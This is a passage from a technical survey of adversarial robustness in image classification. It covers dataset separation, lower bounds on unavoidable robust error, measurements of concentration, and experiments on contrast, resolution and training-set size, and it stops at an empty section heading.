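The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. If a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, its distance from the original is the largest difference between horizontal neighbours. At a sharp edge between black and white, this difference is close to 1, the maximum, although both versions show the same thing. Images of the same class can thus be as far apart as images of different classes.

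*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes separation from clustering. It calls a dataset R-clustered if any two images of the same class are at most 2R apart, and aligned if it is also r-separated with r greater than R. In an aligned dataset, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, never makes a mistake.

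They measured five datasets, and none was close to being aligned. In every class of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, some two images had an ℓ∞ distance of 1.0, meaning that at least one pixel value was at its minimum in one image and at its maximum in the other. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes were only 0.211 apart. The largest distance within a class is a harsh criterion, since one odd pair of images decides it, but the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier depends on all the test images. On CIFAR-10 this accuracy was 18.23% with ℓ∞ distance, where guessing gives 10%. It rose to 35.46% with ℓ2 distance and 39.59% with ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the changes to all pixel values. On MNIST it was 78.92% with ℓ∞ and 96.92% with ℓ2. (The main text of the paper prints the ℓ∞ error rates, such as 81.77% for CIFAR-10, in a column headed "accuracy".)

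The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof also chooses the nearest class, but it has access to every possible image of each class, so an unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class. With only the CIFAR-10 training images, the nearest image of the same class is typically almost half the brightness range away, about as far as the nearest image of another class, so the argument has no margin.

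Park and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the images, but their measurements don't support such a strong claim. Two classes could, for example, fill two parallel strips, each 1 unit long, with a gap of 0.2 between them. A classifier whose boundary runs down the middle of the gap is robust to any change smaller than 0.1, even though images in the same strip can be five times as far apart as the strips are. With only a few training images in each strip, the one nearest to a new image will often be in the wrong strip. Poor nearest-neighbour accuracy therefore shows that pixel distances are a bad guide for learning the classes from 50,000 images. It doesn't show whether a robust classifier exists. Ordinary networks reach over 99% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the classes are at least distinguishable.

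Park and colleagues' ℓ2 measurements are also useful because a single pixel dominates them less easily. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 2.83 apart, so r is 1.4, almost three times the usual budget of 0.5. The most distant images within each class are between 46 and 52 apart, nearly as far as opposite corners of the pixel cube (55.4). CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of same-sized images, has a smallest ℓ2 distance of zero, so it must contain identical images with different labels. They report a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.067 for CIFAR-100, which can only be correct if those duplicates are excluded. This distance is 17/255, barely more than the 16/255 that a budget of 8/255 requires.

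A class can be this wide even if its images vary in relatively few independent ways. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of natural images, which is roughly the number of these ways. Two methods gave about 10 and about 24, compared with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The regions that neural networks assign to a class had many more dimensions. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the same two methods gave about 250 and about 150, and less robust networks tended to have higher values. Whole images therefore seem to form long, thin sets rather than compact clusters. This structure differs from the one that rounding relies on, which is the clustering of single pixel values.

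### Counting the errors that no classifier can avoid

The smallest distance between images of different classes determines only whether a classifier can be robust on the whole dataset. If a few images are too close together, a classifier may still be robust on all the others. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore count how many errors are unavoidable. When two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can turn both into the same image, so a classifier can be right about only one of them. They look for as many such pairs as possible without using any image twice, so that each pair forces a separate error.

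They express this as a problem of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Match every image of one class with an image of the other, at a cost of 0 if the two are within 2ε and 1 if they are not. If C is the lowest possible average cost and the classes are equally common, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack is

(1 − C)/2.

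Suppose each class has 100 images and at most 30 pairs are close enough to conflict. Then C = 0.7 and the lowest error is 15%, or 30 of the 200 images. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this error, so the bound is exact for a given set of images.

They compared the bound with the results of robustly trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The gap grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets the bound is zero. In CIFAR-10, no two training images of different classes are closer than 54/255, so no pair can conflict until the budget reaches 27/255. Yang and colleagues cite the zero bound as further evidence that robustness and accuracy are compatible, but it follows from the same distances that make the dataset r-separated, so it is not independent evidence. It also does not cover images outside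 the sample.

Conflicts appear at larger budgets. According to Park and colleagues, the two closest MNIST training images from different classes are 2.40 apart in ℓ2 distance. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, which researchers have used for MNIST, an attacker can turn both into the same image, so every classifier must misclassify at least one of them.

Counting pairs is not enough when there are more than two classes. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) list every set of images from different classes that the attacker can turn into the same image. They allow the classifier to choose labels at random. Let q be the probability that it labels a given image correctly under the worst attack. The values of q in each set can add up to at most 1, because the classifier receives the same image whichever one the attacker starts with. Maximizing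 the average q under these limits is a linear program, and its solution gives the best achievable robust accuracy.

Knowing which pairs of images an attacker can make identical is not enough to determine the best robust accuracy. For example, three equally common images may come from three different classes, and the attacker may be able to make any two of them identical. If the attacker can't make all three identical at once, the classifier can be right half the time on each by choosing at random between the two possible labels. If all three can become the same image, the classifier's probabilities of being right on each add up to at most 1, so the best robust accuracy falls to a third.

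The number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of classes, so Dai and colleagues also limit the size of the sets they consider. This can only lower their estimate of the unavoidable error, but at the usual budgets the estimate closely matched a separately computed upper bound. They found a much larger gap between adversarially trained networks and the optimum than earlier work had found for two classes. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, also found that they could leave out the larger sets without harm, and developed faster algorithms that they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

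All these bounds count errors, but networks usually train on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which also depends on the confidence of the prediction. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the theory to such losses. Researchers can then compare a network's training loss with the lowest possible one, but the problem of drawing conclusions from a finite sample remains.

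### Measuring concentration in real images

The impossibility theorems based on concentration of measure assume that every set of errors lies close to almost all images. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether this holds for real datasets. For an error rate α and a perturbation budget ε, they looked for the set that contains at least a fraction α of the images and is smallest after being enlarged by ε in every direction. If the enlarged set contains a fraction h of the images, a classifier with a clean error of at least α can have a robust accuracy of at most 1 − h, which they call the intrinsic robustness.

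Searching all possible sets is impossible, so they searched a restricted family. They selected the images in the densest parts of the dataset, grouped them into clusters and drew a high-dimensional box around each cluster. They treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Enlarging this region by ε shrinks the boxes, and the images that fall out of them become vulnerable. A set outside the family might grow more slowly, so, apart from sampling error, the method can only underestimate the intrinsic robustness.

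On CIFAR-10, they found a region that held 5.94% of the test images and grew to 18.13% at a budget of 8/255. To compare fairly with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, they also looked for regions with a similar clean error. On CIFAR-10, a region with a clean error of 14.2% grew to 29.2%, while the network's error rose from 12.7% to about 53% under attack. The gap was much smaller on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with 8.3% for the region and 10.7% for the network.

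Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, and for some normal distributions it is the set that grows most slowly. They tried cuts along the directions in which the images vary most, placing each one so that the required share of images lay on one side. They checked the method on 784-dimensional normal data, for which theory gives an exact answer. A set with half the probability must grow to at least 84.13%, and their method found one that grew to 84.18%. The boxes had given no useful estimate for this data.

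The best half-space that Prescott and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 contained 5.22% of the test images, and only 6.28% after it was expanded to allow perturbations of 8/255. A classifier that made errors only in the original half-space would therefore have a clean error of about 5% and a robust accuracy of 93.7%, close to the 95% that this much clean error allows. On MNIST, with perturbations of 0.3, the error region grew from 1.25% to 1.75%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

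That conclusion is well supported, but 93.7% is not a realistic target. A classifier that is wrong only on the brightest 5% of images would be very robust, because changing every pixel by at most 8/255 changes the average brightness by at most 8/255, so an attacker can reach the error region only from images just below the cutoff. But building this classifier would require already knowing the true label of every other image, including every altered one. Like the theorems on concentrated spaces, the calculation also counts only mistakes about the true label of the altered image, so it would give the same result with random labels and doesn't test whether images of different classes are close together.

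Zhang and Evans (2021) make this criticism themselves in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*. For two normally distributed classes, they prove that the error region that grows most slowly is a half-space on the far side of one class. Images there are the easiest to classify, but real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between classes. To get a more realistic estimate, they consider only error regions with ambiguous images.

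Zhang and Evans measured ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. If 90% of people see a cat and 10% a dog, and the official label is "cat", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that the best robust networks got wrong scored between 0.17 and 0.23 on average, so Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17 in the error region.

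For classifiers with a clean error of at least 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, and the best model in the survey by Bunzel, at 75.28%, is still below the limit. A future network could exceed 82% without contradicting the theory of Zhang and Evans, although they describe that figure as the most one can hope for. Their search covered only regions made of high-dimensional cubes, and a region of another shape might grow more slowly.

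Ambiguous images also explain only part of the remaining failures. Zhang and Evans let an adversarially trained network skip the 2% of test images with the most uncertain labels, and its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. Without skipping, the network failed on 40.5% of images under attack, but fewer than 20% of all images have a label uncertainty of 0.1 or more, so over half of the failures were on images that people label almost unanimously.

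## Experiments that change the images and watch robustness change

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in subject, colour, contrast and the spacing of their classes, so comparing them doesn't show which difference makes MNIST easier to defend. Researchers can learn more by altering one property of the images, keeping the labels, and training and testing new networks on the altered images.

### Greyer digits and starker photographs

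Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made MNIST more like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 more like MNIST. To smooth a digit, they blurred it and then kept, at each pixel, the brighter of the original and blurred values. The strokes stay intact but gain a grey halo. To saturate a photograph, they pushed each pixel value x away from mid-grey:

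x → 1/2 + sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2.

Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull pixel values towards grey, and an infinite level turns every value into 0 or 1. At level 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and 0.4 becomes 0.17.

They trained two networks on each version, one normally and one adversarially. They then attacked the adversarially trained one with PGD, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The attack started from the altered images, not the originals.

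| Images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-valued | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
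| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, two-valued | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Smoothing MNIST images hardly affects the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, but it lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack by up to 12 points. Saturating CIFAR-10 images to level 8 lowers the clean accuracy of ordinary networks by less than 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 35 points.

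Accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so Ding and colleagues also trained MNIST networks with a method that certifies robustness. They could certify 97.0% of the two-valued test digits but only 62.3% of the original ones. The 97.0% is higher than the network's 95.1% accuracy on the original digits under attack, so a weak attack can't explain the advantage of two-valued digits.

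Changing the images can make them harder to classify but easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training reached 92.7% clean accuracy, and adversarial training reached 65.3% accuracy under attack. Ding and colleagues then replaced each picture with a drawing of its edges, which has only two pixel values. Clean accuracy fell to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%. Brightening or darkening the CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera exposure might, changed the trained networks' robustness considerably but left clean accuracy almost the same. A robustness score therefore depends partly on how the images were photographed and processed.

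### Why clean accuracy can stay the same

Ding and colleagues use the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error for a given distribution, to explain the difference. If an image transformation is invertible, a classifier can undo it and then apply the old Bayes classifier, so the lowest possible clean error doesn't change. But undoing the transformation may turn a small perturbation of the transformed image into a large one, so robustness can change.

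Ding and colleagues give an example in which images are spread evenly over the pixel cube. If the label depends on whether the first pixel value exceeds 1/2, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can flip it only when that value lies within ε of 1/2. This happens for a share 2ε of images, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255. Now suppose an invertible transformation rearranges the images so that the label depends on whether the average of all d values exceeds 1/2. The average of thousands of independent values is almost always very close to 1/2, and the attacker can shift it by the full ε. Ding and colleagues prove that the Bayes classifier then fails under attack on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of images, which is 92% for d = 3,072 at the same ε, even though its clean error is zero in both cases.

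However, the Bayes classifier is not always the best choice under attack. In the second case, a classifier that gives every image the same label has a robust error of only 50%. The classifier with the lowest robust error is called the adversarial Bayes classifier. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives examples in which the adversarial classifier's boundary lies near that of the ordinary Bayes classifier, but here the two differ completely. The example therefore proves only that high clean accuracy can rule out robustness, not that no robust classifier exists.

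For saturated photographs, one can construct a robust classifier directly. On the scale from 0 to 255, the two pixel values closest to mid-grey are 127 and 128. Saturation level 8 moves them to 0.375 and 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can't push any value across the middle. A classifier that uses only whether each value is above or below mid-grey is then immune to every allowed change. Results on the two-valued images show that such a classifier can reach about 80% accuracy, which is close to what adversarial training achieved at level 8. At level 4, the values 127 and 128 end up almost exactly 0.031 from the middle, so an attacker can still just push them across.

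This protection exists only because the attacker acts after the saturation. An attacker who can alter the original photograph can change a value from 127 to 128, a difference of 1/255, and saturation to level 8 magnifies that change to 0.25. The experiment shows how robustness depends on the data, but it doesn't test saturation as a defence.

### What the change in robustness does not come from

Ding and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. One was that saturation leaves the attacker less room, because a black or white pixel can move in only one direction without leaving the allowed range. But when they let the attack go outside that range, accuracy fell by at most 2 points on any version.

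Saturation also moves the classes further apart. To test whether distance alone matters, one experiment reduced the contrast of original and two-valued digits until the average ℓ2 distance between the closest images of different classes was 7.12, the same as for smoothed digits. Accuracy under attack was 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the original digits and 98.6% for the two-valued ones. Robustness was thus quite different even at the same average distance, at least for trained networks.

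The gap between training and test images suggests that poor generalization also limits robustness. On unaltered CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 90.3% of its training images but only 43.2% of test images. At level 8, the figures were 99.8% and 78.1%. Ding and colleagues also found that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 test images was still rising with more training data when they reached the full training set.

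On unaltered CIFAR-10, the best model in Bunzel's survey has since come within 3 points of the level 8 result at the same budget. Most of the 35-point gain from saturation therefore reflects how hard it was to learn a robust classifier in 2019, rather than a limit set by the photographs. A fragile network doesn't prove that no robust classifier exists.

### Digits and objects in the same images

In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) kept the images the same and changed the task. They enlarged MNIST digits to 32 × 32 and averaged each one, pixel by pixel, with a CIFAR-10 photograph. Some networks learned to name the digit in the blended image, and others learned to name the object. They did not use adversarial training on any of the networks.

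The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of the full budget along the sign of the gradient. Kunhardt and colleagues averaged the accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 and divided it by the clean accuracy. The result, R, is 1 if the attack never lowers accuracy. The table gives the mean over 20 fully trained networks of each kind.

| Network | MNIST | Blend, naming the digit | CIFAR-10 | Blend, naming the object |
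|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.034 | 0.023 |

On the same blended images, R was 3.5 times higher for digits than for objects with ResNet50, and 6.5 times higher with the simpler network. MNIST's robustness thus comes partly from the task, not just from the set of images and the volume it fills.

Adding a photograph roughly halved R for digits, so the images matter too. But averaging also halves the digit's contrast, which makes the same budget twice as large relative to the strokes, and the design doesn't separate this effect from the distraction of the photograph. The comparison between tasks is fairer because the blend halves the contrast of both the digit and the object. A stronger attack might change the size of all these differences.

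Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, varied only the contrast of the images. Networks trained on MNIST at half contrast kept about 98% clean accuracy, but their accuracy under the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 16/255 was up to 33 points lower than at other contrast settings. Higher contrast usually helped on CIFAR-10 as well, although doubling it sometimes hurt at the largest budget. The likely reason is that halving the contrast halves every distance between images, while the budget stays the same.

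Their results on image size were mixed. Without a defence, MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 were more robust than larger ones in almost every test. On CIFAR-100, the original 32 × 32 images did better than both smaller and larger versions. ImageNet networks scored at most 3.1% under attack at every size, too low to show a trend. Resizing can also affect how well a network trains. On resized CIFAR-10 images, Pan and Zufelt could not get above 65% clean accuracy unless they started from weights trained at the original size.

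### The same photographs at four resolutions

Enlarging a small image adds pixels without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started from large images and shrank them to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one.

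For each combination of collection and resolution, they trained each of four network designs in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, training on images cleaned by JPEG compression, and training on images cleaned by a denoising network. This gave 192 networks, each trained at only one resolution.

They asked first whether the classes are localized, meaning that nearly all of a class lies in an exponentially small volume. For each class, they found the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then drew the smallest box with sides along these directions that contained all the images, and calculated

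λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n,

where n is the number of pixel values. The box thus has volume e^(−λn), compared with 1 for the whole pixel cube, and its sides have a geometric mean of e^(−λ).

| Collection | Average class λ, 32 × 32 | Average class λ, 96 × 96 | Whole collection λ, 32 × 32 | Whole collection λ, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
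| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For an average VegSeed class, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. With values like these, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing at realistic perturbation budgets. At λ = 0.80, it becomes informative only when the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about 0.25, which is hundreds of times what the attacks needed.

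The box around the whole collection is almost as small as the box around a single class, so most of this localization is not specific to a class. Neighbouring pixels in any sharp photograph have similar values, and more so at higher resolution, so the box becomes very thin in the directions that represent fine detail. Enlarging the images by duplicating their pixels would reduce the box's volume to zero without making the classes any easier to separate. But the classes also shrink relative to their collection. For VegSeed, the difference between the two λ values grows from 0.37 to 0.60.

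The estimates also depend on heavy augmentation. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than n images, and n is 27,648 at 96 × 96, while a VegSeed class has 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe the augmentation as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true class. Many sides of the box may reflect variation in these alterations rather than variation among seeds.

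The sample size also biases λ. The 30,000 copies outnumber the dimensions almost tenfold at 32 × 32 but only slightly at 96 × 96, and fitting principal components to so few images per dimension makes the thinnest directions look thinner than they are. For independent, normally distributed images, this bias alone would raise λ by about 0.37 from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96. That is less than a fifth of the rise for VegSeed, but the bias could be larger for copies that resemble each other.

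Even a perfect estimate of λ would leave out the distance between classes, so these measurements support the necessary condition for robustness but not the sufficient one.

### Smaller changes per pixel, but not smaller in total

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked every network with a version of PGD tuned to find the smallest change that altered the prediction. They recorded the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

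The ℓ2 length of the whole change is √(n·MSE), where n is three times the number of pixels. The table gives this length for the most robust network at each resolution, with MSE in millionths.

| Resolution | VegSeed MSE | VegSeed ℓ2 | Food-30 MSE | Food-30 ℓ2 | ResynthDB MSE | ResynthDB ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 667 | 2.9 | 316 | 2.0 | 71.1 | 0.9 |
| 128 × 128 | 100 | 2.2 | 149 | 2.7 | 37.5 | 1.4 |
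| 256 × 256 | 73.6 | 3.8 | 86.5 | 4.1 | 6.48 | 1.1 |
| 400 × 400 | 43.2 | 4.6 | 56.8 | 5.2 | 3.08 | 1.2 |

From the lowest to the highest resolution, the MSE falls by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the dimension grows. But the total ℓ2 length rises by more than half on VegSeed and more than doubles on Food-30, so by that measure the best networks became harder to attack. Most of the theorems use the ℓ2 length, though MSE is probably closer to what a person would notice.

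ResynthDB shows no clear trend in total length. Its most robust network at 400 × 400 first shrinks every image to 224 × 224. If the attack changed the shrunken image instead, the last length would be about 0.7. Some individual networks did become weaker by both measures. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the ℓ2 length fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Shrinking the images may also change this task more than the others, since it can remove the fine traces that distinguish one generator from another.

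An attacker who wants one particular wrong label has to change the image more than one who accepts any wrong label. Averaged over the possible target labels, this required 3.8 times the MSE on VegSeed at 64 × 64 and 2.2 times at 400 × 400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6, but rose slightly on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the relative extra change needed vanishes as the dimension grows, but the guarantee is useful only for classes with a modest peak density, which their measurements of λ suggest real classes do not have.

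### Whether the networks or the images are responsible

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) attributes the effect of resolution to the networks. Designers usually give an artificial neuron with n inputs initial weights of typical size 1/√n, so that its output stays in the same range however many inputs it has. An attacker who changes every input by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the output by about n · ε · 1/√n = ε√n, which grows with the number of inputs regardless of what the images show.

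Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove a similar result for most common deep networks before training. In their experiments, the effect persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they penalized large gradients more strongly.

If this were the whole explanation, the change needed per value would shrink as 1/√n and the total ℓ2 length would stay constant. Going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 multiplies n by 39, so the MSE would fall 39-fold. It fell less than that for the most robust networks and more for some undefended ones. One of the four designs resizes all its images to 224 × 224, so its network has the same number of inputs at every resolution. With ordinary training, its MSE still fell by factors of 10, 6.5 and 26 on the three collections, a decline that the number of inputs can't explain.

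Shafahi and colleagues had already found that robustness depends on training. They enlarged MNIST digits by duplicating pixels, which leaves the best possible robustness per pixel unchanged. With ordinary training, networks for the larger digits were much easier to attack. With adversarial training, the ℓ2 change needed to fool them doubled each time the side of the image doubled, as the theory allows. They also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable with either kind of training, so the number of dimensions can't explain the difference between the two datasets.

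A similar argument applies to photographs shrunk by averaging blocks of pixels. A classifier for the large images can average the blocks and pass the result to a classifier for the small images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier tolerates at least as large a mean squared change as the small-image classifier. The best possible robustness per pixel therefore can't fall as resolution rises, although the robustness of the trained networks did.

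Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used bilinear shrinking, which only approximates block averages. Still, on VegSeed, the best network at 64 × 64 tolerated 15 times the MSE of the best one at 400 × 400. The combined classifier would also be only as accurate as the small one, and networks for small images were typically less accurate on clean images. The fine detail that makes high-resolution networks more accurate may be what an attacker can change with the smallest perturbation.

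## Why networks trained on separated data are still fragile

If the CIFAR-10 classes as a whole are as well separated as the collected images, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists at a budget of 8/255. Yet an ordinary network that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 93.8% of the test images correctly without an attack and none under attack.

A network trained on well-separated classes could still be fragile for two reasons. There may be too few training images to determine a robust classifier. Or there may be enough, but gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower its loss, may still arrive at a fragile classifier.

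### The amount of data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a learner needs for accuracy and for robustness. In one of the paper's models, each of two classes follows a normal distribution in d dimensions, with centres at θ and −θ. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A single value therefore carries little information about the class, but thousands together identify it almost perfectly.

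One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The classifier uses the values of an example of class θ as weights. It multiplies each value of a new input by the matching weight, adds up the products and checks the sign of the sum. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 4. For a new input from class θ, the sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,700, so it almost never has the wrong sign.

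An attacker who changes every value by ε in the most harmful direction lowers the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. This total would be 10,000 if the weights were the true centre, but it is about 33,000 when they come from a single noisy example. At ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the sum by about 16,500 and flips nearly every input, although it moves each value only a quarter of the way from one class centre to the other. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise and lowers the total to about 13,000, so the same attack lowers the sum by only about 6,500 and almost always fails.

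For budgets up to 1/4, Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging gives a robust classifier once the number of examples reaches a constant times ε²√d. No other method can succeed with far fewer examples. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d, any learner that doesn't know θ in advance has an expected error under attack of almost 1/2, no better than always giving the same answer, regardless of how much computation it uses or what kind of classifier it produces. Their proof uses only one fixed change per class, so the attacker doesn't need to know the classifier.

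The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on which values the data can take. In a contrasting model, every value is either 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Suppose each of 10,000 values matches with a probability of 60%. If the weights again come from a single example, the weighted sum averages 400 with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is accurate. But changing every value by 0.04 is enough to cancel that average. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any method that learns a linear classifier again needs on the order of √d examples to be robust, apart from a logarithmic factor.

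Replacing each value with its sign before classifying removes this requirement. Each value starts at 1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1 can't alter its sign. The classifier learned from a single example is then exactly as accurate under attack as it is on unaltered data.

MNIST pixels are nearly two-valued, so Schmidt and colleagues tested a similar step there. They replaced a network's first layer with a fixed one that turns each pixel value x into two numbers, max(0, x − t) and max(0, 1 − x − t). Changing a black pixel by less than t doesn't affect the first number, and changing a white pixel by less than t doesn't affect the second. Networks with this layer needed far fewer training images to reach a given accuracy under PGD. At a budget of 0.1, even ordinary training came close to the best robust accuracy of the time. Defences that round pixels also exploit MNIST's nearly two-valued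 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

Schmidt and colleagues' experiments with smaller training sets agree with the theory. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did. These experiments don't establish that photographs obey the √d bound. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy than the data in their model, and that a learner with built-in knowledge suited to real images could need fewer examples.

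### A separated dataset that defeats every learner

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe data on which the number of training examples needed to learn a robust classifier grows exponentially with the dimension. For any number n of training examples, their "No Free Robustness" theorem gives a family of two-class problems that each have a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. A simple method finds a perfectly accurate classifier for every problem in the family, but the robust accuracy of any learner, averaged over the family, is below 51%.

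Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first d − 1 values are each 1 or −1, chosen at random. A table assigns a label, 1 or −1, to every combination of these values, and the family contains one problem for every possible table. The last value is the label multiplied by a small number δ.

For a training set of 60,000 examples, such as MNIST, the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples is about 15.9, which rounds up to 16, so 23 dimensions are enough. The first 22 values have 2²² = 4,194,304 possible combinations.

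Checking the sign of the last value is enough to classify clean inputs perfectly. An attacker with a budget of δ can set that value to 0, so a robust classifier has to determine the label from the other 22 values. A classifier that contains the whole table can do this, and it withstands any change smaller than 1 because such a change can't reverse the sign of any of the 22 values.

A learner, however, has seen and can remember the labels of at most 60,000 combinations, or 1.4% of the table. The rest of the table could contain anything, so any guess about an unseen combination is right half the time, averaged over all tables. The learner's robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.4% + 98.6%/2 = 50.7%. Raising it to 99% by memorizing the table would take about 16 million examples, and each additional dimension doubles that number.

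Two inputs with different labels differ in at least one of the 22 values, so they are at least 2 apart. The classes are therefore r-separated with r = 1, however small δ is. Even when δ is 0.001, which makes r a thousand times the perturbation budget, no learner can find the robust classifier from 60,000 examples. So a large ratio of r to ε, such as the 3.4 measured for CIFAR-10, does not guarantee that the available data are enough to learn a robust classifier.

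The theorem averages over all tables, and nearly all of them look like random noise. Photographs have regularities that a learner can exploit, so CIFAR-10 may be much easier than this construction. Experiments are needed to measure how much easier it is.

Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the number of training examples needed. Suppose each input consists of d values between 0 and 1, and some classifier withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to δ. With 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches an average accuracy of at least 99% under changes of up to δ/2. The proof divides the input space into boxes with sides of about δ. With that many examples, a new input almost always shares a box with a training example, while examples of other classes are at least 2δ away.

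With the margin of 27/255 measured for CIFAR-10, the formula gives 37 · 10³⁰⁷² images. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, but the number of images needed is still too large to collect. Prach and Lampert estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 28 from how slowly the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the dataset grows. They calculate that reducing this ℓ2 distance to about 1 would require at least 10³¹ images, so a practical method has to generalize much better than a nearest-neighbour classifier.

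### Robust accuracy on real images

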